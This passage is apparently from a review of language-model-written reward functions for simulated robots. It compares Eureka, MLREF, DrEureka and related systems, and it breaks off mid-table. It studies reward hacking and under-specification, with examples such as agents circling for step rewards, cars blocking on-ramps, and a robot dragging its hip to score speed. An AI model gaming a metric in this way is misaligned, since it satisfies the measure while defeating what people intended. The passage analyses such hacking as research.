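Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R∗*, separate the structure of a reward function from its numerical parameters. Their system keeps a population of reward functions, recombines parts of their code, and tunes the parameters in a separate step. They report better results than earlier methods and human-designed rewards on a range of robot tasks.

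Liu, Wang and colleagues' *MLREF* (2026) revises individual modules of a reward. It keeps a permanent pool of named modules, each with a description and its own code, and a reward is a weighted sum of some of them. The language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite modules. If every new version of the pool performs much worse than the best result so far, MLREF goes back to the previous pool. This rollback addresses a weakness of Eureka's loop. Liu and colleagues found that Eureka's results fell sharply after a strong first round on a task in which one hand throws an object to the other.

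MLREF sets each module's weight partly from the language model's judgement and partly from the correlation between the module's reward and the success metric over the course of training. Using this correlation works against style. If crouching makes a humanoid faster, the reward from a module that favours an upright torso will tend to fall as speed increases, and the module's weight will fall too. A module that keeps posture constant will have no clear correlation with the success metric.

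Liu and colleagues report an average of 3.29 on the seven Isaac Gym tasks, 25 per cent above RF-Agent. Their individual scores show that this lead comes from one task:

| Normalised score | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published average, seven tasks | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| Cabinet task alone | 5.1 | 9.4 | 13.7 |
| Average of the other six | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.56 |
| Average with each score limited to 3 | 1.83 | 1.70 | 1.76 |

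MLREF opened the cabinet in nearly every attempt, compared with 70 per cent for RF-Agent and 40 per cent for Eureka, so the gain on that task is real. But with Ma and colleagues' limit of 3, Eureka would come first. On ten two-handed tasks, MLREF had the best average success rate, 0.71 against 0.66 for Eureka, but it was best on only two, while Eureka was best on five. RF-Agent's advantage with GPT-4o also shrinks when the cabinet task is excluded, to 1.34 against 1.19. Its lead with the smaller model shrinks less, to about 1.25 against 0.83.

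The choice of language model can matter more than the search method. In tests on three tasks, MLREF kept 73 per cent of its performance without the module pool, but only 41 per cent when GPT-4o replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The most recent system in this line, *R²E* (2026), gives the model three roles (Explorer, Guardian and Evolver) and keeps the best rewards from the whole search as a reference. It leaves open how to learn from failed rewards and when to stop revising.

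### Naming what went wrong

All these systems search for better rewards without first finding out why the bad ones fail. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat revision as debugging. Their main tests use MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In one of these, DoorKey-8×8, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and the environment rewards it only at the end.

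They found two common faults in rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in one attempt. The first, which they call reward flooding, occurs when small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding about 5 per cent of the time. The second was misreading the interface, for instance by confusing the numbers that stand for actions or using data fields that did not exist.

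Their method trains a policy for 500 episodes and applies simple rules to the results. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20 per cent, it warns the model of reward hacking, where the agent may be collecting reward without doing the task. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the reward may be too weak. After up to three revisions of the reward, it trains a new policy for 3,000 episodes. The table gives success rates for this method and several alternatives, averaged over about ten runs each. KeyCorridor is another grid world with a key and a locked door.

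| Method | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No added reward | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One attempt by the model | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revision from raw numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision from numbers and a fixed list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revision with the full diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Best of three first attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Hand-written reward | 100.0% | 29.2% |

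Raw numbers helped little or not at all, which fits Ma and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 does worse when it sees only F. Most of the improvement came from the fixed list, which is the same regardless of what happened in training. The remaining gap between the list and the full diagnosis could be due to chance, given the variation between runs. Choosing the best of three attempts also did nearly as well on DoorKey.

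In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave the one-attempt version the same list of faults and a complete description of the interface, then compared it with the revised version using three language models on the two tasks. Revision changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, but none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the success rate on DoorKey was already 99.5 per cent without revision. A small Eureka-style search with the same number of model calls and training episodes did at least as well as the full diagnosis. Much of the benefit of revision in these grid worlds may therefore come from information that the first prompt could have included.

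The diagnosis failed on locomotion. HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated runners, have no defined point of success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero while rewards reached about 2,000. This triggered the reward-hacking warning in every round, and the model removed components that had been working. On Hopper, an agent trained on the standard reward for the same number of episodes scored 882, against 525 with this form of revision. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one based on whether reward is rising or falling, which stopped the false alarms but produced no reliable gain.

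Hopper also shows that a single training run may reveal little about a reward. Wang and colleagues trained policies on five rewards with five random seeds each. The choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96 per cent of the variation in results on DoorKey but only 7 per cent on Hopper, although both estimates are imprecise. When chance has this much influence and each of 16 rewards is trained only once, the best result may be mostly due to luck.

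### What the statistics leave out

Eureka's reflection includes only the reward components, F and the episode length, so it doesn't show the order in which a humanoid moves its legs unless GPT-4 has written a component that measures it. The values it includes are averages over many simulated robots, which lose detail.

Suppose one humanoid runs with its torso level at 1.18 metres, and another hops so that its torso spends equal time at 1.00 and 1.36 metres. If the height component is exp(h/10), where h is torso height in metres, its average would be 1.13 for both. If they also matched in speed, effort and episode length, GPT-4 would receive the same text for both.

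GPT-4 can add a reward component for foot contact or vertical movement, and the next reflection will include it. But GPT-4 would have to do so without evidence of a problem in the statistics it receives, and the new reward would still have to score highest on F in its round.

The loop can find a particular style of movement when the goal specifies that style. Ma and colleagues used a Eureka reward to train a simulated hand to spin a pen. They first trained it to turn the pen to random orientations, then to follow a fixed sequence of orientations that made up the spin. Reaching these targets in order meant spinning the pen as intended, and the hand learned to complete many cycles in a row. The humanoid's metric doesn't include such a sequence for a stride, so that information has to come from outside the statistics, for example from a person's comments or a model that watches the video.

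## Why a policy can score well and behave in the wrong way

Lee and colleagues compared rewards on 12 tabletop tasks, one of which is to lift a peg and stand it upright. Policies trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward succeeded in every attempt, and so did policies trained on Eureka's rewards. A VLM then used videos to rate how well both sets of policies followed the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policies from the hand-written reward averaged 0.96 and Eureka's averaged 0.46. A search guided by success would rank the two equally despite this difference, because both had a success rate of 1.00.

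A success metric reduces a whole run to one number, and many different behaviours produce the same number. Training determines which one the agent learns. It starts from random movements and makes small changes that raise the reward, so it tends to end at a behaviour that is easy to reach from those movements. For a humanoid that keeps falling over, a low crouch is probably easier to find than a balanced stride. If one behaviour scores slightly higher than the rest, training favours it, however odd it looks.

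Better learning algorithms can make the problem worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that researchers had used for years before it learned to cartwheel. The cartwheeling runner beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine flawed rewards in four environments. Training on the flawed reward lowered the true reward in five cases, and in four cases the agent's behaviour changed abruptly as its model grew larger.

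### Choosing between two runners

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a search produces two running policies, and a viewer rates the style of each from 0 to 1.

| | Speed (m/s) | Style | Speed + 0.5 × style | Speed + 1 × style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crouched runner | 6.0 | 0.3 | 6.15 | 6.30 |
| Upright runner | 5.6 | 0.9 | 6.05 | 6.50 |

Selection by speed picks the crouched runner. If the score is speed + w × style, the upright runner wins when

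5.6 + 0.9w > 6.0 + 0.3w

which means that w must exceed about 0.67. The weight w is the speed, in metres per second, that the person would give up to go from the worst style to the best.

The threshold is the difference in speed divided by the difference in style, so it can change during a search. If a later round produces a crouched runner that reaches 6.4 metres per second, the threshold doubles to about 1.33. A weight that was large enough for the upright runner to score higher in the first round may then be too small.

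Eureka revises only the highest-scoring reward function from each round. If a policy runs upright but 0.4 metres per second slower than the winner, its reward function is discarded, along with whatever part of it produced the upright posture. Adding style to the score helps only if at least one candidate already has good style, because Eureka can select only from the policies that training produced.

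### Three places where style gets lost

Reward code can leave out the style intended in the task description. For example, the Ant's leg-waving reward measured waving as joint speed, so trembling earned as much as a proper wave.

A policy can miss the intended style even when the description spells it out. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) asked for three gaits from a simulated four-legged robot and described the leg pattern of each. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together, and in a pace, legs on the same side do. A canter has three beats: one hind leg, then the other hind leg with the diagonal foreleg, then the remaining foreleg. Eureka's policies scored 80 per cent for the trot and 75 per cent for the pace, on a measure that combines leg coordination with speed, smoothness and staying up. The canter was measured by the share of strides with the right pattern,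 and Eureka scored 0.8 per cent, while Text2Reward scored 68 per cent from the same description. Each figure comes from a single selected policy, so luck may explain part of the difference. But both systems received the canter's pattern in the description, so Eureka lost it at some later point.

The success metric can also ignore aspects of style that the reward code includes. Eureka's humanoid reward had a term for torso height, but Eureka selected the reward by forward speed alone. Finally, the metric can leave out part of what was intended, as when it measures only speed though the goal is to run well, or only a package's final position though the goal is careful delivery.

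*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* classifies such mismatches by cause. In misweighting, the reward includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance, as with the tiny weight on torso height. In an ontological error, the reward uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as joint speed for waving. In a scope error, the reward measures something over too small a range, which is similar to checking the package only when it arrives.

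Sadikoglu and colleagues combine all these losses in one quantity, the behavioural gap:

Δ(r, T) = E[d(τ, T)]

Here r is the reward, T is the requested task, τ is a rollout of the policy trained on r, and d is the distance between that rollout and what the user meant. An example of this distance is a robot that is supposed to trot but pulls itself along with its front legs and drags its hind legs. Because d depends on the user's judgement, a search can only estimate it.

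### Reward hacking and under-specification

People often call all of these failures reward hacking, but published definitions are narrower. Skalse and colleagues compare two reward functions, usually a "true" one and a proxy that stands in for it. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. In other words, the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

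"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a result above one that the owner likes more. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Hackability also depends on how much the rooms differ in value. If they are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning only the kitchen.

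The same applies to the two runners, one upright and one crouched. If the person's true preference is speed + 1 × style, the upright runner is better, and speed ranks the two in the wrong order. If the person cares half as much about style, the crouched runner is better, and speed ranks them correctly. Whether the crouched runner counts as reward hacking therefore depends on how much the person cares about style, which they may never have stated.

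In the peg example, the success metric gave a tie where the VLM's output showed a clear difference. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a simplification if it turns some of the true reward's preferences into ties but never reverses a preference or creates a new one. This formalises under-specification, in which a measure fails to distinguish behaviours that the person would.

Ties in reward rarely last once the agent has many policies to choose from. Suppose an upright and a crouched runner are equally fast, and the person prefers the upright one. If the upright runner stumbles in a very small share of its runs, its average speed falls below the crouched runner's, but the person still prefers it, so the two rankings conflict. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions where every stochastic policy is available, a pair of reward functions is unhackable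 only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. For a finite list of policies, such as the 16 from one round of Eureka, there are always unhackable pairs outside these two cases. Skalse and colleagues consider their definition arguably too strict, and they stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily lead to hacking.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy reaches, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In one test, a few self-driving cars influence traffic made up mostly of human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under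 normal driving, but the trained cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. Adding a penalty for straying from the base policy's typical states and actions raised it to −1,150, better than ordinary driving.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy by imagining typical behaviour. This may be why speed seems a sensible measure of running, since most fast runners people have seen were upright and moved their legs alternately. A simulated humanoid doesn't start out with this gait, so training can find fast movements that the designer didn't have in mind.

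By this definition, the crouched runner may not be hacking, because it scores higher overall than an upright base policy that runs at 3 metres per second with a style of 0.9 (6.3 against 3.9 when w is 1). *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Whether a policy counts as hacking depends heavily on the base policy. If the base is the policy trained on the hand-written peg reward and the VLM's rating is the true reward, Eureka's peg policy counts as hacking, provided the two measures correlate under the base policy.

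The table below applies these definitions to the three losses. The true reward is the metric in the row for the loss between reward code and metric, and the person's intention in the other rows.

| Where the loss occurs | Example | Effect on the ranking | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description to reward code | Trembling a leg earns as much as waving it | Tie | Under-specification |
| Reward code to success metric | Walking in circles earns more than reaching the goal | Reversal | Reward hacking |
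| Success metric to intention | Two peg policies both succeed every time, but one follows the instruction better | Tie | Under-specification |
| Success metric to intention | Crouched runner beats the upright one that the person prefers | Reversal | Hackable for Skalse and colleagues; hacking for Laidlaw and colleagues only if it is worse than the base |

Eureka defines the goal of reward design as maximising the metric. Under that definition, the crouched runner is the correct answer, and the error is in the choice of metric.

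The same problem can arise with text. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true acceptability of an answer, s is a spurious feature that raters happened to reward, and α is between 0 and 1. Training for a higher reward can raise s at the expense of q. The paper constructs a simple case in which training lowers the true acceptance rate, even though the reward seemed to predict acceptance before training.

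### Mistakes in hand-written rewards

Human designers had these problems before language models began writing rewards. Booth and colleagues quote advice from a standard textbook by Sutton and Barto that a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Style is part of the "how", so a designer who followed this advice would leave it out of the reward.

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. Sadikoglu and colleagues also cite that paper for the claim that 89 per cent report sub-optimal rewards, but the main text of Booth and colleagues' paper gives only the 92 per cent figure.

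Designing a reward by trial and error can overfit it to one learning algorithm, so that it works well in the setting where the designer tested it and poorly elsewhere. Booth and colleagues measured this in a version of the grid world with food and water. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, a simple algorithm, and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent without hunger. Then they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Changing the learning rate instead gave a correlation of 0.11.

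They also tried 107 rewards with four algorithms. The correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Agents trained on one of these rewards averaged 232,055 steps without hunger under one algorithm and 107 under another.

Eureka selects its rewards using one algorithm with fixed settings, so those rewards could be overfitted in the same way. A posture term that produces an upright run under one algorithm might not do so under another, though Booth and colleagues did not measure style.

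In a second study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same grid world. Although the reward consisted of just four numbers, 53 per cent submitted one whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. Booth and colleagues tested for overfitting in 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 (68 per cent) had passed over an earlier reward that did much better than their submitted one with at least one standard algorithm. Almost all participants (97 per cent) added intermediate rewards, although the available algorithms could learn from the success signal alone.

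Participants most often wrote invalid rewards because they scored each state by how good it seemed, without considering how rewards add up. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards was to stay at the water and drink, collecting 0.3 at every step.

A language model's reward is just as easy to misread in this way. A reward that Lee and colleagues print for the package task gives 8.0 for success and at most 0.15 per step for each of two posture terms. The posture terms matter more than they appear to because they are added at every step. With the discount factor of 0.98 used in training, they total up to 0.30 / (1 − 0.98) = 15 over a long run. All the per-step terms together total up to 55, so if success ends the run, the agent may get a higher total reward by waiting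 near the goal than by finishing the task.

In the sample run, the humanoid ended up crouched against the package close to the target, without registering success. Its upright score had fallen from 0.41 at the start to 0.09 by step 50. Some reward components have different names in the run's log than in the printed code, so this calculation may not fully explain the result. It does suggest that a low weight on posture was not the only cause of the crouch. Training may have failed to find a policy that could push the package while standing upright.

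### Success and alignment measured separately

Lee and colleagues compared success with alignment on the 12 short tabletop tasks for a robot arm in ManiSkill and on four longer tasks from HumanoidBench, a benchmark for simulated humanoids. The humanoid tasks were pushing an object, delivering a package, going through a door and making a basketball shot. The team ran Eureka with GPT-5 and the same training budget as their own system.

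Each benchmark's own test determined success. For alignment, GPT-4.1 rated five videos of each policy four times each, on a scale from 1 to 5. With three training runs per task, this gave 60 ratings. Lee and colleagues say they divided the ratings by 5, but that would make the lowest possible score 0.2, and they report lower ones. They probably rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill alignment | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench alignment |
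|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Hand-written dense reward | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Success signal alone | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The text of the paper gives the hand-written HumanoidBench rewards scores of 0.08 for success and 0.25 for alignment, while the table has 0.05 and 0.16. The text is probably wrong, because the paper's main chart shows the same values as the table, and the results for individual tasks in its appendix average to them.

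Eureka's averages on HumanoidBench also hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Eureka success | Eureka alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Package | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Door | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Basketball | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Only the package task clearly combines high success with poor alignment. The instruction was to walk to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal, but Eureka's humanoid threw it. Lee and colleagues write that Eureka "frequently" solves tasks through misaligned behaviour, but on these four tasks the evidence comes mainly from the package task. The door policies failed, and the push policies scored about equally well on both measures.

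The hand-written reward did not solve the package task. The appendix gives it a success rate of 0.00, although a caption in the paper mentions kicking or throwing and describes both Eureka and the hand-written reward as successful.

On the 12 short tasks, policies that succeeded usually also behaved as intended. Eureka succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time on nine of them, and its alignment was 0.88 or higher on all of those nine except the peg task. A robot arm has few ways to pick up a cube and move it to a target, so a policy that succeeds has usually done roughly what the instruction asked. But a humanoid can move a package with its hands, chest or feet, and any of these can pass a check on where the package ends up.

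The instructions also differ between the two benchmarks, which makes it harder to tell how much task length matters. For ManiSkill, Lee and colleagues used the official task descriptions. The description for plugging in a charger covers picking it up, inserting it and the condition for success, but not the manner, so a policy can hardly violate a style requirement on that task. HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so they wrote their own, and the one for the package task includes a style requirement, "maintain contact".

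The judge's prompt also covered goal completion, correct actions and correct order, but not smoothness or posture, so an arm that completed a task jerkily could still get full marks. The high alignment scores on the short tasks therefore show that the policies followed the instructions, but they are weak evidence of how natural the movements looked. The judge also made errors, such as giving a perfect score to basketball policies from Lee and colleagues' own system that never registered a success.

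## Turning words about style into measurable terms

When a trained agent moves in the wrong style, one natural fix is to describe the style in the prompt. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Video2Reward* while testing a system that writes rewards from videos. They ran Eureka on a simulated humanoid and four-legged robot, first with its usual task text and then with sentences asking the robot to "run like real humans" or "amble like real dogs". They compared each robot's movements with a video clip using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one recording to align it with another and then measures the remaining distance between them.

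| Distance from the clip (lower is closer) | Four-legged, ambling | Four-legged, running | Humanoid, running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, usual text | 34.2 | 94.5 | 8.24 |
| Eureka, "like real dogs" or "like real humans" | 44.7 | 130.4 | 8.25 |
| Hand-written reward | 26.4 | 64.1 | 8.72 |

With the new wording, the four-legged robot's movement was 31 per cent further from the ambling clip and 38 per cent further from the running clip. The humanoid's results hardly changed.

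Zeng and colleagues conclude that the language model, which learned from text, does not understand the mechanics of how a dog walks. They also note that the usual text gave clearer guidance, because it included the goal of following randomly chosen forward, sideways and turning speeds. The experiment replaced that text with a new sentence that mentions no speeds, instead of adding "like real dogs" to it, so the loss of those targets could explain the whole result. The humanoid fits this explanation, because its usual text contains no target speed.

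Eureka apparently still chose reward functions for the four-legged robot by how well the robot tracked the target speeds, so a more dog-like gait would not have made a reward function more likely to be chosen.

### Descriptions that name events

The gait descriptions that Sadikoglu and colleagues used to test ROOT are more specific. They name the legs that move together, such as the diagonal pairs in a trot, and a programmer can check this with four readings that show which feet are on the ground. In two of their other tasks, the four-legged Ant has to creep forward "like a spider" or crawl sideways "like a crab", both with coordinated legs and a low body.

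Eureka did well on the trot and pace, but scored only 1.0 per cent on the spider and 1.8 per cent on the crab. The robots, simulators and scoring formulas also differed, so the wording doesn't explain all of the difference. But the animal descriptions left out what the scoring checked. The spider score requires diagonal legs to move together, and the crab score requires the same of legs on the same side, so a policy could move in a plausibly crab-like way and still fail.

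The high scores for the trot and pace may not be entirely due to the wording either. For those two gaits, ROOT's template for writing rewards requires a term for the timing of foot contacts, so its language model did not have to add one unprompted.

Eureka's failure at the canter showed that naming the events is not always enough. A reward can check at any instant whether two feet are on the ground together, but it needs a record of what happened before to check the order of the canter's three beats.

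*SayTap* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to turn a command into a pattern of foot contacts, which a trained controller then carries out. This approach solved 10 more of the 30 test tasks than the alternatives tested.

### A trot reward from foot contacts

A simple trot reward needs only the four contact readings. Four feet make six pairs, two diagonal and four neighbouring (side by side, or one behind the other). The score g is the fraction of these pairs that match a trot, in which diagonal feet agree (both on the ground or both in the air) and neighbouring feet differ.

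| Feet on the ground | Diagonal pairs that agree | Neighbouring pairs that differ | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front left and rear right (trot) | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Front left and rear left (pace) | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 0.33 |
| Both rear feet and one front foot (dragged hind legs) | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| All four | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0.33 |

Of the 16 possible combinations of foot contacts, only the two trot stances score above 0.5. A robot that paces gets about a third of the maximum score, and one that drags its hind legs gets at most half.

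However, a robot that stands still on one diagonal pair of feet gets the maximum score at every time step. It scores higher than a robot that actually trots, because a trot has moments when all four feet are on the ground or all are in the air.

Multiplying g by forward speed, capped at a target such as 0.5 metres per second, makes the reward for standing still zero. But a robot that slides along on one diagonal pair of feet, with the other two always raised, still gets the full reward. The reward therefore also has to require the pairs to alternate.

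DeFazio and Zhang (2021), in *Leveraging Human Knowledge to Learn Quadruped Locomotion Policies*, explain why this requires memory. If all four feet are on the ground, which pair should lift next depends on which pair was in the air before. Their reward therefore records which diagonal pair the robot last lifted. On an ordinary step, the robot earns the distance it moved forward, Δx, less a small charge for energy. When it lifts the other pair at least 5 centimetres while keeping the remaining feet down, it instead earns

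10,000 × tanh(Δx)

where tanh is a function that leaves small values almost unchanged and keeps the result between −1 and 1. Holding one pair up brings no further bonuses. Marching on the spot brings bonuses of zero, and moving backwards makes them negative. To ask for a pace instead, the designer only has to change which feet make up each pair.

DeFazio and Zhang also gave the policy access to this record. In simulation, the policy learned all three gaits they tried (trot, pace and bound) faster than policies trained on the same reward without the record. For the pace, giving the policy the current foot contacts instead of the record worked about as well.

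The bonus still favours short, quick steps, which the designer may not have intended. The robot chooses an action 24 times a second, so at 0.5 metres per second it moves about 2 centimetres per time step. A time step with a switch then earns about 208, compared with about 0.02 for one without. At a given speed, a robot that switches twice as often earns almost twice as much.

### Combining style with the task

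Designers usually combine a style term with the task reward in a weighted sum, as in the score for the crouched and upright runners. A robot can therefore make up for poor style by doing better on the task. If the weight on style is too small, the robot may learn to ignore style, and if it is too large, the robot may hardly try the task. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) warn that a dominant safety term can make a policy far too cautious.

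The weights can also be fragile. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier reward for a small drone that summed five terms, with multipliers from 1 to a billion. The drone flew smoothly in simulation, but in real flight its motor signals oscillated rapidly. Small changes to the neural network or the simulator could make training fail.

Multiplication makes it harder for one part to compensate for another. In DrEureka, GPT-4 wrote this reward for a four-legged robot that had to run at 2 metres per second:

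exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5|h − 0.34|) × exp(−5e) × L × exp(−0.1‖Δa‖)

Here v is forward speed in metres per second, h is torso height in metres, e measures how far the torso is from level, and Δa is the change in the robot's commands since the previous step. L is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise. No factor can exceed 1, so running faster than 2 metres per second cannot make up for a crouch.

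Within those limits, the robot can still trade one quality for another. A torso 10 centimetres too low reduces the reward by 39 per cent, and so does running 0.5 metres per second too slowly, so a centimetre of height is equivalent to 0.05 metres per second of speed. In Eureka's humanoid reward, at a running speed of 5 metres per second, a centimetre was equivalent to only about 0.002 metres per second, although the humanoid is also a much larger robot.

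The usual problem with multiplying terms is that one bad factor hides progress on the others. For a robot lying on its side, the factor for a level torso is about 0.0008. If the robot goes from lying still to sliding forward at 1 metre per second, the speed factor rises from 0.14 to 0.37, but the total reward rises by less than 0.0002. A plain sum of the same terms would rise by 0.23. If a joint is beyond its limit, L makes the whole reward zero, so the robot gets no credit for improving anything else.

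L is an example of a gate, a condition that switches reward on or off. Designers also use gates to apply a style term only when it makes sense. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) describes a robot that can lift one leg to handle objects. Its reward includes a trot term that compares how long the feet have spent on the ground and in the air. Diagonal feet should have matching times, and each foot's time on the ground should match its neighbour's time in the air. The term applies only while the robot is walking on all four legs, so it doesn't penalise normal standing.

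An agent may be able to exploit a gate if it can control the gate's condition. If "walking" means moving faster than some threshold, the robot can avoid the trot penalty by moving just below that speed. Defining "walking" as having received a command to walk prevents this.

Style can be specified through hard constraints instead of weighted reward terms. Training then maximises the task reward subject to limits on quantities such as body tilt or joint speed. The designer sets these limits in physical units and does not have to decide how much speed a degree of tilt is worth. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) reports training several legged robots this way, in simulation and on real hardware, while tuning only one reward coefficient.

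A constraint rules out unacceptable behaviour but does not rank the acceptable options. If a humanoid runs faster in a crouch and its torso must stay above 1.1 metres, it will probably run with its torso at about 1.1 metres. A constraint also needs a numerical limit, which is easier to choose for tilt than for a "relaxed" stride. If the limit is too strict, the agent may never find a policy that satisfies it.

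Constraints can also interfere with the reward. One method, Constraints as Terminations, may end an episode when the robot breaks a limit, and in effect it multiplies the reward for that step by the chance that the episode continues. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) points out that this weakens penalties just when they matter. For example, a penalty of −4 for using too much power shrinks to −1 if the robot also breaks a limit and has a 25 per cent chance of continuing, and it disappears if the episode is certain to end.

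They solve this by writing every such term as a reward between zero and some maximum, such as exp(−x) instead of −x. Breaking a limit then always reduces the reward. In simulated lunar gravity, their four-legged robot with an arm never broke a hard limit, and the time it spent beyond its soft limits was as little as a tenth of that for a robot trained without constraints.

### A safety instruction in DrEureka

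DrEureka extends Eureka to policies that are trained in simulation and then run on real robots, and it tests whether a better task description helps there. Ma and colleagues observe that a robot can often raise its simulation score by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally, so Eureka's search tends to select rewards without safety terms. They therefore added a safety instruction to the task description.

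For the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, the basic text specified only a forward speed of exactly 2 metres per second. The longer version added that the policy would run on a real robot and should be steady, with as little change in its commands as possible. It also included requirements that the torso stay level at a height of about 0.34 metres and that the legs move smoothly and avoid their joint limits. Almost every phrase corresponds to a factor in the multiplied reward above.

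Without the instruction, GPT-4's final reward was a sum:

exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25‖Δa‖ − 0.25‖ω‖

where ω is the torso's rotation speed. The two penalties encourage smooth and steady movement, but neither says how high the torso should be.

| Prompt | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| With safety instruction | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| Without safety instruction | 1.83 | 0.00 |

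In simulation, the robot trained without the instruction ran faster, but it dragged three feet and its hip along the ground. On the real track, it fell face-first at the starting line. With the instruction, the robot learned a natural gait that also worked on the real machine, although it ran more slowly there than in simulation.

Ma and colleagues trained both of these policies without domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other physical properties. When they added randomisation to training with the reward written under the safety instruction, the average real-world speed rose to 1.66 metres per second. A policy trained with a reward and randomisation chosen by humans reached 1.32 metres per second.

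In both cases, the search selected rewards by how close the robot's speed v was to the target of 2 metres per second, using exp(−(v − 2)²/0.25) summed over the steps of an episode. The dragging gait scores higher on this metric, with 0.89 per step at a steady 1.83 metres per second, compared with 0.70 for the other gait at 1.70. The instruction probably helped because it put safety terms into most or all of the rewards that GPT-4 wrote. If every candidate reward penalises a low or tilted torso, the search can pick the fastest policy without picking one that makes the robot drag its hip.

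The instruction does not specify which legs should move together, and the reward has no term for foot contacts. The height and balance requirements ruled out this bad gait, but they would not distinguish a trot from a pace if both kept the torso level. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the wording, because GPT-4 wrote one reward as a product and the other as a sum.

The person who writes such an instruction also does part of the reward design. For example, they had to know that 0.34 metres is a suitable torso height for this robot. For the harder task of balancing on a yoga ball, GPT-4's prompt included instructions to keep the safety terms small and to multiply any term based on motor torque by about 0.00001.

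## Corrections and comparisons from people

DrEureka's safety instruction worked because someone knew beforehand what to ask for. Often, though, people find out what is wrong with a robot's movement only by watching it. Several systems therefore replace the success metric F with a person, who watches videos of trained policies and, depending on the system, either comments on them in words or chooses between them. The language model then revises the reward based on this feedback.

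### Four comments on a running humanoid

For the humanoid with the squat jump, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write one reward per round instead of Eureka's usual 16, and they replaced Eureka's automatic reflection with a person's comment. They kept the comments colloquial so that giving them would need no expertise. Over the session, GPT-4 wrote five rewards and received four comments.

| Reward | Lines added | Other changes | What the person noticed |
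|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward speed, less charges for effort and for joints at their limits; a fixed penalty for falling | | Forward squat jump |
| 2 | Difference between two joint positions; penalty for having both feet off the ground; bonus for a vertical torso | | "Duck walk" with alternating legs and a very low torso |
| 3 | Reward set to −1 when the torso is below 1 metre; bonus equal to torso height | Weight on the vertical torso doubled | Hopping on one foot |
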